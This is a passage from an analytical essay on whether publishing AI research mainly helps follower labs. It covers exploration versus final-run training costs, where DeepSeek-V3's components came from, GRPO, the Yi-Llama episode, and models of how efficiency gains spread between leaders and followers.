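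Leaders can also be bad at copying. Nathan Rosenberg and Edward Steinmueller argued in a 1988 paper that American companies were poor imitators because they valued breakthroughs and paid too little attention to learning from others, while Japanese companies worked seriously at adapting and improving foreign technology. Golder and Tellis give the example of Matsushita, which generally let Sony innovate first and then competed through its skill in manufacturing and marketing. This earned it a nickname that means "electronics that have been copied". If Rosenberg and Steinmueller are right, followers may gain more from open research partly because leaders read too little of what followers produce. A leader could then reduce the imbalance by reading more, without publishing less.

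Some technologies are hard to copy even for a skilled and determined imitator. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that this is true of modern weapons. Before the First World War, Germany matched new British battleships fairly quickly. China has had far more trouble matching American fighter aircraft, especially their engines, despite extensive cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that plans are no longer enough to copy them. Much of the knowledge an imitator needs can't be downloaded, because it lies in engineers' experience and their organisations' routines. Fighter programmes take decades, however, so China may still catch up even though it hadn't by 2019.

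### How AI papers compare

AI methods fit Arrow's description of information better than most inventions. An imitator in Mansfield's study might have had to build a pilot plant to learn whether its version worked, but an AI laboratory can run published code on a small model the same day. Because each attempt is cheap, the laboratory can also fill in missing details by trial and error, as the Tsinghua and ByteDance team did with DeepSeek's method.

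But that team worked with a fairly small model. The largest training runs are more like Gilli and Gilli's jet engines. The know-how they require is harder to replace, because engineers gain it mainly by carrying out such runs.

AI developers need compute as manufacturers need factories. A published method doesn't supply the chips needed to use it, just as British technology didn't supply Russia with capital. A paper can still reduce the cost of building a model if it describes a more efficient method, as the Chinchilla research did. If the method doesn't change the cost of the final training run, a reader can save only on exploration. If exploration took a fifth of the original model's budget, the reader can save at most a fifth. If it took four-fifths, a reader with enough chips and good engineers could build the same model for as little as a fifth of the original cost.

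## How much of the cost of a model can a reader skip?

Exploration seems to take most of the money. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of what OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies each spent on compute for research and development. That spending covers exploration and execution but not serving customers.

### How large is the final run?

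AI companies rarely disclose how they use their compute, so Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research costs over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on R&D compute in total.

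Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and the high ones $1.2 billion. Its central estimate for GPT-4.5 and the other models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year was roughly $500 million, or 10% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

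The guess about accounting makes little difference. Final runs accounted for 8% if OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, and 12% if it didn't spread them. The cost of GPT-4.5 matters more, since at $1.2 billion that run alone would have accounted for 24%.

The Chinese figures have a firmer starting point, because MiniMax and Z.ai reported their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the cost of training the models that each company released about three months later. For most models, they calculated the cost as

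cost = C/(3600 × P × u) × p,

where C is the number of calculations in the training run, P is the most calculations a chip can do per second, u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and p is the price of one chip for an hour. Suppose a run takes 3 × 10²⁴ calculations on Nvidia's H800 chip, which can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ per second. If the chips average 25% of full speed and cost $2 an hour, the run takes 3.4 million chip-hours and costs $6.7 million. With 35% and $1.50, the cost falls to $3.6 million, and with 15% and $3, it rises to $16.9 million. Denain and Wu didn't know the true values, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values, mostly within these ranges.

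| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% chance that it lies between 6% and 24%. This figure is too low because the total still includes exploration for Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only computing services that it bought from other companies, so its true share may be below 12%. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for how efficiently chips run during reinforcement learning, which makes the estimates for reasoning models especially rough.

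The OpenAI figures are two years old, and exploration may have grown faster than execution since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on track to reach about $9 billion in 2025, although the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to R&D. That figure doesn't separate exploration from execution.

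### What does the rest pay for?

A large part of exploration is test runs at different scales. Papers help most with the cost of exploration, because a reader who knows which method worked can skip the alternatives. But the reader still has to check that the method works with its own data and chips, and at the size of model it plans to train.

Some of these tests take a lot of compute, and the amount is rising. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each one. Among the innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. If that trend continues and developers keep publishing such innovations, each new paper describing one will save its readers more compute than the last.

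Laboratories also train models that they never release. Some of these are failures, which a reader can avoid repeating. They use others internally, such as to generate synthetic data for training other models. To make V3, DeepSeek first trained specialist models for areas such as programming and mathematics, then used them to write training examples. A reader can copy this procedure but must still pay to train the specialists and generate the examples, unless someone releases the data.

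The remainder includes basic research, some of which is for models that don't exist yet. A follower that only wants to match today's model doesn't need that work, and a paper about today's model doesn't replace it. The follower also doesn't need the research behind products it doesn't plan to copy. OpenAI's final runs included one for Sora Turbo, a video generator, and the company presumably spent money on exploration for it too. Dividing OpenAI's whole R&D bill by the cost of its final runs therefore exaggerates how much a follower could save on any one model.

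Growth exaggerates the savings further, because when a company's budget is rising quickly, much of this year's exploration is for next year's larger models. If the exploration behind OpenAI's 2024 models had cost only half of what the company spent on exploration that year, execution would have been 18% of the models' cost, and a perfect copier would have cut that cost by a factor of 5.5 rather than 10.

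### How much does partial copying save?

Let e be the share of the original cost that went on execution, and s the share of exploration that a reader can skip. If the final run costs the reader the same as it cost the original developer, then

reader's cost ÷ original cost = e + (1 − e)(1 − s).

If execution is 10% of a model's cost and exploration is the other 90%, a reader who skips all the exploration pays a tenth of the original cost. A reader who skips half of it pays 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 of the original cost, so the model is only about 1.8 times cheaper.

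| Exploration skipped | Times cheaper if execution is 10% | Times cheaper if execution is 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 4.3 |

A reader who has to repeat 10% of the experiments pays almost twice as much as one who repeats none, because that 10% costs nearly as much as the final run. The details that papers leave out are therefore expensive. For the largest models, filling a few gaps like those the Tsinghua and ByteDance team faced could use up much of the saving.

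R&D compute is also only part of an AI company's costs. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, but some of that compute serves customers. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. A company with the same budget that skipped 90% of its R&D compute would save $3.7 billion, or 38% of its total costs. It might also save some researchers' salaries.

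### What does DeepSeek's $5.6 million cover?

The best-known figure for the cost of an AI model comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours and less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

This number excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers test a component by training one model with it and another without it. People often cited it as the price of catching up with American laboratories. DeepSeek had called it the cost of "full training", which is easy to take for the cost of the whole project, but the company explained the exclusions in the next sentence.

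DeepSeek described some of these experiments in the same report, in enough detail for a rough estimate of their cost. It tested three techniques, each on a small model and a large one. Training both models with and without each technique would take twelve runs. The computation in a run is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token) multiplied by the number of training tokens. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The small test models had about 2.4 billion and trained on 1.33 trillion, so each needed 0.6% as much computation as V3. The large ones had about 21 billion and trained on 0.54 to 0.9 trillion, so each needed 2 to 3.4%. If DeepSeek carried out all twelve runs separately, they took almost a fifth as much computation as the final run, which would add about $1 million at the same price.

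DeepSeek also published a test of a technique that failed. When it tried a simpler way of rounding the numbers in part of the training calculation, a model with 16 billion parameters failed to train properly. Readers who know this can avoid paying to repeat the experiment.

DeepSeek had already tested the main parts of V3's design in its previous model, V2. It also used an internal version of R1 to write reasoning examples for V3. The V3 report lists only $10,000 for post-training, which presumably doesn't include the cost of developing R1.

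DeepSeek's total R&D cost for V3 is unknown. If the $5.6 million final run made up the same share of R&D spending as at OpenAI, the total would be about $58 million. With MiniMax's share, it would be $25 million. Neither share necessarily applies to DeepSeek, but they illustrate how much more than the final run the whole project could have cost.

The figure seemed astonishing partly because people compared it with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model from scratch. It's fairer to compare the final training runs of two models. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the usual rule of six calculations per active parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, or about 3 to 15 times as many. The gain in efficiency is real, but it's a saving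 on execution, and the comparison doesn't show how much either company spent on exploration. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likewise describes many claims about how cheap R1 was as overstated.

The $5.6 million is closer to what someone who already had DeepSeek's recipe, data, software and engineering skill would pay to rent the chips and repeat the V3 training run. DeepSeek also had to pay for exploration, and so would a reader who had only part of the recipe.

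### Do followers actually skip it?

Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works "could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost". They predict that followers that skip exploration will spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than a leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the ranges are so wide.

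*Keeping up with the GPTs*, another Epoch AI article, is more sceptical. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't removed the need to experiment. Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method the day it came out, its training run might take three months, while the leader kept improving.

This is good evidence that followers don't get exploration for free, but they could still be saving a lot. Suppose that MiniMax and Z.ai were rebuilding OpenAI's models on a smaller scale, that without outside knowledge they would have divided their spending as OpenAI did, and that copying saved them nothing on the final run. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs would then mean that it skipped about 64% of the exploration and cut its R&D compute bill by a factor of 2.4. Z.ai would have skipped 24%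 and cut its bill by a factor of 1.3. So a company can skip most of the exploration and still spend more than three-quarters of its R&D compute outside final runs, as MiniMax does.

These numbers are only illustrative, since the assumptions are probably wrong. For example, a follower might spend the money it saves on trying new ideas. Two companies might each spend $100 million on exploration and $20 million on final runs. One could have saved $200 million by reading papers and be spending its whole exploration budget on developing its own methods, while the other has learned nothing from anyone and is repeating old experiments. Their accounts would look the same, although only the first had benefited from publication.

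Even a clear saving might not come from reading papers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 13 million exchanges, and such distillation could also have reduced MiniMax's need for experiments.

To measure how much money published papers save MiniMax and Z.ai, researchers would need to know what the two companies would have spent without those papers. Comparing their spending with OpenAI's doesn't show this, because OpenAI uses published papers too. It built its models on Google's transformer, so it spent less on exploration than it would have if Google had kept the design secret.

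## What have Chinese labs taken from Western publications, and what have they added?

DeepSeek also built on the transformer. Its V3 model is useful for tracing what DeepSeek took from earlier research, because R1 is based on it and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3's parts in detail and cites the papers behind most of them. The table groups the main parts by where the people who introduced them worked.

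| Origin | Part | What it does | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | Transformer | Sets the overall design | Google, 2017 |
| West | Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | Google, 2017 and 2020 |
| West | SwiGLU activation | Lets the network compute more than weighted sums | Google, 2020 |
| West | RMSNorm normalisation | Keeps the numbers in each layer within a stable range | Universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, 2019 |
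| West | AdamW optimiser | Decides how far to change each weight at each training step | University of Freiburg, 2017 |
| West | Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict the token after next as well | Meta, 2024 |
| China | Residual connections | Add a layer's input back to its output | Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, 2015 |
| China | Rotary position encoding | Tells the model how far apart two tokens are | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 |
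| DeepSeek | Latent attention | Shrinks the memory the model needs while writing | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Small and shared experts | Let the experts specialise more | DeepSeek, 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Load balancing by bias | Keeps all the experts busy | DeepSeek, 2024 |

The mixture of experts is probably the borrowed part that saves the most computation. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all of every layer. In a mixture of experts, much of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, puts its training at 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, needs 2,448 billion.

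*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and that the French company Mistral had used one in a language model by January 2024. It concludes that DeepSeek-V3's architecture was not an "out-of-the-blue breakthrough".

Rotary position encoding, a Chinese method, lets attention take account of word order, which it otherwise ignores. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The difference between two tokens' angles therefore depends only on how far apart they are, so it is the same for the third and fifth tokens as for the seventh and ninth. Meta used the method in Llama, so labs that later copied Llama's design got it from an American company.

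DeepSeek changed some of what it borrowed. Meta's version of multi-token prediction predicts the extra tokens independently, while DeepSeek's predicts them in order, so each can depend on the one before. The second predicted token is right 85 to 90% of the time, and V3 can use it to generate text 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek also used constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, for questions whose answers a program can't check. In this method, a model judges answers by written principles, and its judgements guide the training.

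### What DeepSeek designed itself

A language model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory as it writes, to avoid computing them again. V3 has 128 attention heads. With ordinary attention, each head would need a 128-number key and a 128-number value, so every layer would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token.

Latent attention stores a summary of 512 numbers instead. One learned matrix compresses each token into the summary, and others expand it into keys and values for all the heads. The model also stores 64 numbers that carry the rotary position information, for a total of 576, about a 57th as many as ordinary attention stores. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, each token takes 70 kilobytes. A text of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes, whereas ordinary attention would need 400.

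Google researchers had already published methods that save memory by having several attention heads share the same keys and values, and Llama 3.1 405B uses one of them. It needs 516 kilobytes per token to store keys and values, about seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Llama has about twice as many layers, so it needs 3.6 times as much per layer.

According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), models that share keys and values perform worse than models with ordinary attention, while models with latent attention perform better. DeepSeek's V3 report describes latent attention's performance only as comparable to that of ordinary attention. Zhao and colleagues credit the sharing methods as "significant inspiration" for work on the problem. Latent attention is a new approach to a problem that Western papers had helped to define.

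DeepSeek made similar kinds of changes to the mixture of experts, using more, smaller experts. If a layer has 16 experts and each token goes to two, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting every expert into four and sending each token to eight of the 64 takes the same amount of computation but allows 4.4 billion combinations. V3 has 256 of these smaller experts in most layers and uses eight per token. It also has one shared expert that processes every token, so the others don't all have to learn the same things.

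A mixture-of-experts model can work poorly if its router favours a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router chooses them even more often. Google discouraged this in its models by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes a model worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with an adjustment to the router's scores. After each training step, the score of an overloaded expert falls by 0.001 and that of an underused one rises by 0.001. Suppose expert A scores 0.62 for a token, expert B scores 0.60, and only one can be chosen. Normally A gets the token. But if A has been overloaded for 30 steps, its adjusted score is 0.59 and the token goes to B. The adjustment affects only the choice of experts. The model still uses the original scores to weight each chosen expert's output.

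In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion weights, the new method raised the score on a programming exam from 40.2 to 46.3, although the score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 68.3 to 67.2. A further experiment suggests that the gain doesn't depend on removing the penalty. When DeepSeek used a penalty that required even use of experts only across a whole batch of texts, rather than within each text, small models did as well as with the new method. The older penalty seems to have been too strict, because it makes sense for a model to use some experts more than others on a text about mathematics.

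### GRPO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepSeek's best-known training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had published in 2017. The Tsinghua and ByteDance team later fixed problems in GRPO.

Both methods measure whether an answer is better than expected. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict the main model's score. If the critic predicts 0.25 on a hard problem and the answer scores 1, the answer is 0.75 better than expected, and training makes it more likely. The critic is usually about as large as the main model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It's also hard to train, because it must predict the score at every token, while the answer is usually scored only at the end.

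GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same problem. If one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.6. The rest of GRPO is largely PPO, including the cap on how much an update can change a token's probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also classes GRPO as a PPO variant.

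The simplification has drawbacks. The model has to write many answers to each problem (Shao and colleagues used 64), and in the basic version every token in an answer gets the same credit, including any mistaken steps in a correct solution. GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. Shao and colleagues compared it with simpler methods but not directly with PPO, so it's unclear whether dropping the critic reduces accuracy.

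The same paper also contributed a dataset, which owes less to earlier algorithms. Shao and colleagues searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for mathematical text. They trained a simple classifier on a public collection of such pages, used it to find more, then had people label promising websites and retrained it. After four rounds they had 120 billion tokens, almost seven times as much mathematical web text as Google had used for its Minerva model. Their base model then scored 36.2% on the competition problems, compared with 33.6% for the largest Minerva, which was 77 times bigger. Common Crawl was available to anyone, but nobody had published such a large mathematical collection from it.

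### Whose research counts as Western?

Some of the research that Chinese labs took from American companies had been done by Chinese people in China. Residual connections are the clearest example. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, all at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, introduced them in 2015 in ResNet, a network for recognising images. Networks with many layers had been hard to train, so the team added the input of each block of layers back to its output. The block then only had to learn what to change. Google's researchers later put a residual connection around every attention step in the transformer, and DeepSeek's V3 has them too.

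RMSNorm is also a mixed case. Its first author, Biao Zhang, had studied at Xiamen University and developed it with Rico Sennrich while working in Edinburgh. It counts as Western if sorted by employer, but would be partly Chinese if sorted by where Zhang trained.

The Stanford Review's *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece by students, argues that in 2021 the Chinese AI papers that mattered came from Microsoft's laboratory, and that Chinese universities mostly adapted American work. That's too sweeping, since rotary position encoding came from a Shenzhen company that year. But the article is right that the laboratory trained many researchers who later worked for Chinese companies. Jian Sun, for example, left for Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company, though Kaiming He went to Facebook in the United States.

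The subsidy argument depends more on who paid for the research than on where the researchers came from. ResNet fits the argument well because Microsoft's shareholders paid for it and everyone could read about it. But ResNet also shows that secrecy is a limited remedy, because even if Microsoft had kept the method to itself, the people who understood it best would still have been in Beijing, and other companies could have hired them.

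### Did Chinese research follow American topics?

Kai-Fu Lee, who founded Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in 1998, thought that open research would help China. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he argued that once a breakthrough has happened, the advantage soon shifts away from the few elite researchers who can make such discoveries. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* quotes him as saying that the "openness and speed" of AI research make this shift easier. He expected China to do well in the next stage because it had many capable engineers and entrepreneurs and a lot of data.

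Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, tried to measure how closely Chinese researchers had followed American ones. They took about 713,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2019 and compared the keywords in papers with only Chinese addresses to the keywords in papers with only American addresses. They measured similarity by dividing the number of keywords both groups used by the number either group used. If one group used 1,000 keywords, the other used 800, and 300 were the same, there would be 1,500 different keywords and the similarity would be 300/1,500 = 0.2.

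They then compared each year of American papers with Chinese papers from the same year and later ones, and counted the years to the closest match as the lag. American papers from 2007, for instance, most resembled Chinese papers from 2016, a lag of nine years. The lag averaged 5.6 years for 2000 to 2009. It then fell from five years in 2010 to one in 2015, and disappeared in 2018.

The end of this trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data stop in 2019. American papers from 2018 could be compared only with Chinese papers from 2018 and 2019, so the method couldn't have found a lag of more than a year. The result for 2015 is more convincing, since the method could have found a lag of up to four years and the best match was only one year later.

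Similar keywords don't prove imitation either. Researchers in both countries might have taken up a topic because of a discovery elsewhere, or because faster chips had made it practical. Nor do keywords measure a paper's quality. Chinese papers' share of the most-cited fifth was at first about half their share of all papers, and rose until the two were nearly equal. American papers' share of the most-cited fifth was almost always more than one and a half times their share of all papers. So by the late 2010s Chinese researchers were working on the same questions as American ones at nearly the same time, but their work was less influential on average.

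Min and colleagues think China benefited from the worldwide move towards open papers and algorithms, but also from researchers who had trained abroad and from weak protection of data. They didn't estimate how much each contributed. Their comparison also left out papers that Chinese and American researchers wrote together. Between 2017 and 2021, 6.1% of these joint papers were among the most-cited 1%, compared with 4.9% of papers with American but no Chinese authors and 3.3% of papers with Chinese but no American authors.

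### From Llama's design to new ones

Chinese companies kept up with research topics but couldn't immediately match ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, many Chinese labs first built on Meta's Llama. Some used its weights. The Chinese-LLaMA-Alpaca project, for example, added Chinese words to Llama's vocabulary and trained the model further on Chinese text. Others used only Llama's design and trained their own weights.

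The best-documented case of a Chinese lab borrowing a Western model's design is Yi, from 01.AI, which Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023) reports that a developer found Yi had exactly the same structure as Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights). In the Hugging Face discussion that the developer, ehartford, opened, a commenter noted that Yi had its own tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), with a vocabulary twice as large as Llama's.

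01.AI agreed to restore Llama's tensor names. It apologised for the confusion and said it had renamed the tensors for its experiments and forgotten to change them back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. The company denied intending to hide where the design came from.

People have often cited Yi, 01.AI's language model, as proof that Chinese AI depends on American technology. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, disputes this. It argues that all modern language models use the same building blocks, and that Meta didn't invent any of the differences between Llama 2 and the original transformer. Those differences were already public, so 01.AI could have found every innovation in Llama's design in papers.

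But knowing which published parts work well together is valuable too. Meta had tested its combination in large training runs, so 01.AI could skip some of that work. It could also use software that other people had written for Llama, and it later thanked the Llama community for reducing the work of building a model from scratch. Yi is therefore evidence that 01.AI saved work by using what others had released, though this included Meta's code and example as well as papers. 01.AI still had to collect the data and pay for the training run.

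DeepSeek went through the same phase quickly. Its first general language model, described in January 2024, largely followed Llama's design. That month it also published its new design for the experts, and in May it released V2, which combined this design with latent attention. Meinhardt and colleagues link the popularity of such efficient designs in China to American export controls on AI chips. If they are right, Chinese labs had a stronger reason than American ones to improve the efficiency of published designs.

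Chinese labs have since begun to redesign attention itself. In his *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), given to the House committee on China in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes the sparse attention in DeepSeek's V3.2 model. It first uses a calculation that needs little compute to pick the earlier tokens likely to matter, then applies full attention only to those. Z.ai has adopted the method.

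The other example comes from Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. In most layers, its design replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size summary, which the model updates as it processes the text. The remaining layers still look back over the whole text. The summaries let the model handle up to a million tokens with much less memory and computation.

Chinese labs were still reading Western work closely in 2025, but they were also reading one another's. In Moonshot's design, the layers with the fixed-size summary extend Gated DeltaNet, a method from researchers at MIT and the American chipmaker Nvidia, while the remaining layers use DeepSeek's latent attention. The architecture of Moonshot's K2 model closely resembles that of DeepSeek's V3, but Moonshot trained K2 with a modified version of Muon, an optimiser that the American researcher Keller Jordan had described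 in a blog post.

### Following and contributing

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that people often put China a year or two behind the United States, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He said China would always be a follower unless that changed. Chinese companies, he said, had got used to making money by applying other people's innovations, and China should contribute more as it grew richer instead of free-riding. He thought Llama's design was a reasonable choice for a company that wanted a product quickly, but said DeepSeek needed to study new designs because its aims were more ambitious.

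Liang's account of the past is close to Hassabis's complaint about people who read research but don't contribute. It also suits Liang, since it makes DeepSeek look like the company that broke the habit. But DeepSeek had published latent attention and GRPO before the interview, so he could point to contributions.

At a hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan took a more favourable view of Chinese labs as a whole, saying that their papers and technical reports contain "genuine innovations" that American researchers recognise. He regards distillation as a serious problem but doesn't think it fully explains their progress. He also notes that by 2022 as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese, though this figure seems to include people who work in the United States.

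Chan's examples are mostly ways of getting more from limited compute, and he says that American models still lead in overall performance. A lab can invent a better form of attention and still have a model that is several months behind, because it has fewer chips or worse data.

More also depends on the Western contributions than on the Chinese ones. Without latent attention and its own expert design, DeepSeek could still have built a mixture-of-experts model, though it would have needed more memory and probably performed somewhat worse. Without the transformer, it would have had to start from a different kind of network. Chinese labs still depend on Western research for this basic architecture, as do most of their American competitors. For designs built on top of it, their dependence has declined since 2023, when 01.AI could release a leading Chinese model with Llama's structure almost unchanged.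 If Western labs published less now, that would not take the transformer away from Chinese labs or stop Z.ai and Moonshot from reading DeepSeek's papers.

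## Does a published advance help the follower more than the leader?

The transformer improved the models of leaders and followers alike. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of any such improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that any budget, small or large, buys better performance than before.

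Performance is p = fₐ(b), where b is the number of calculations a developer can buy and fₐ, the algorithmic efficiency, converts calculations into performance. The number of calculations is b = fₕ(i), where i is the money invested and fₕ reflects how much computing a dollar buys, so p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). Cheaper chips improve fₕ. A published method improves fₐ for every developer that can use it, including the publisher's rivals.

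Suppose a capability requires a performance of 60. The leader's budget yields 50, the follower's yields 35, and each new method adds 10 to both. The leader gets the capability after one new method. The follower gets it after three, but by then the leader is at 80. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect large developers to keep discovering new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

They also describe cases in which this pattern does not hold. On some tasks, performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain, and each new method brings followers closer. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance because it has built its model into products they already use. In direct contests, such as financial trading, a slightly better model may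 earn its owner most of the rewards.

### Two laboratories, with and without publication

Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that everyone gets each improvement, which is roughly the effect of publishing it. Whether the leader loses anything from publication depends on what would have happened without it.

Suppose a leader has ten units of compute and a follower has one. The leader discovers a method with a compute-equivalent gain of three, meaning it reaches the same performance as the old method with a third of the compute. With the new method, the leader's ten units are equivalent to thirty units with the old one. If the follower gets the method too, its single unit is equivalent to three.

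The gain may also grow with compute. If it grows as compute to the power 0.2, a laboratory with ten times the compute gets 10^0.2, or about 1.58, times the gain. So if the follower's gain is 3, the leader's is about 4.8. The table shows each laboratory's effective compute, which is the compute it would need to get the same results with the old method.

| Case | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio |
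|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Flat gain, published | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Flat gain, kept secret | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Growing gain, published | 48 | 3 | 16 |
| Growing gain, kept secret | 48 | 1 | 48 |

Publishing a flat gain leaves the ratio at ten, and publishing a growing one raises it to about sixteen. The follower does not catch up in either case. But if the leader had kept the method secret, its advantage would have been three times as large, because the follower would have missed the threefold gain that publication gives it.

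Both sides of the dispute can therefore use the same example. Critics of the subsidy argument can compare the gap after publication with the gap before the discovery, while proponents can compare the gap after publication with the one secrecy would have produced. The proponents' comparison is more useful to a leader deciding whether to publish, but it holds only while the follower has no other way to get the method.

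Secrecy looks less attractive to a country than to a company. If Google had managed to keep the transformer to itself, Chinese laboratories wouldn't have had it, but neither would OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Which advances are worth more with more compute?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether real methods give the flat gain or the growing one. They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older network that processes words in order. They trained both designs at many sizes and measured their loss, which is the error in predicting the next token. They then subtracted an estimate of the unavoidable error, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

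The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, a better result. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent advance, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used.

The remaining loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. These exponents imply that a laboratory's gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers grows as its compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1 = 0.39, nearly twice the exponent in the example. If two laboratories with a tenfold difference in compute both switched, the ratio of their effective compute would rise from 10 to about 24.

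That number measures both laboratories against a method they have abandoned. The follower would still need ten times as much real compute to match the leader, but a tenfold advantage in compute now gives a larger advantage in performance. The leader's remaining loss would be 19% lower than the follower's with transformers, compared with 14% lower with LSTMs.

Many other advances seem to give about the same gain at any scale. In ablation experiments on small transformers, Gundlach and colleagues replaced newer components with older ones. The newer components included rotary position encoding, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, all of which DeepSeek used in V3. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain, and transformers with the older components improved with compute at almost the same rate as modern ones. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM,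 gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

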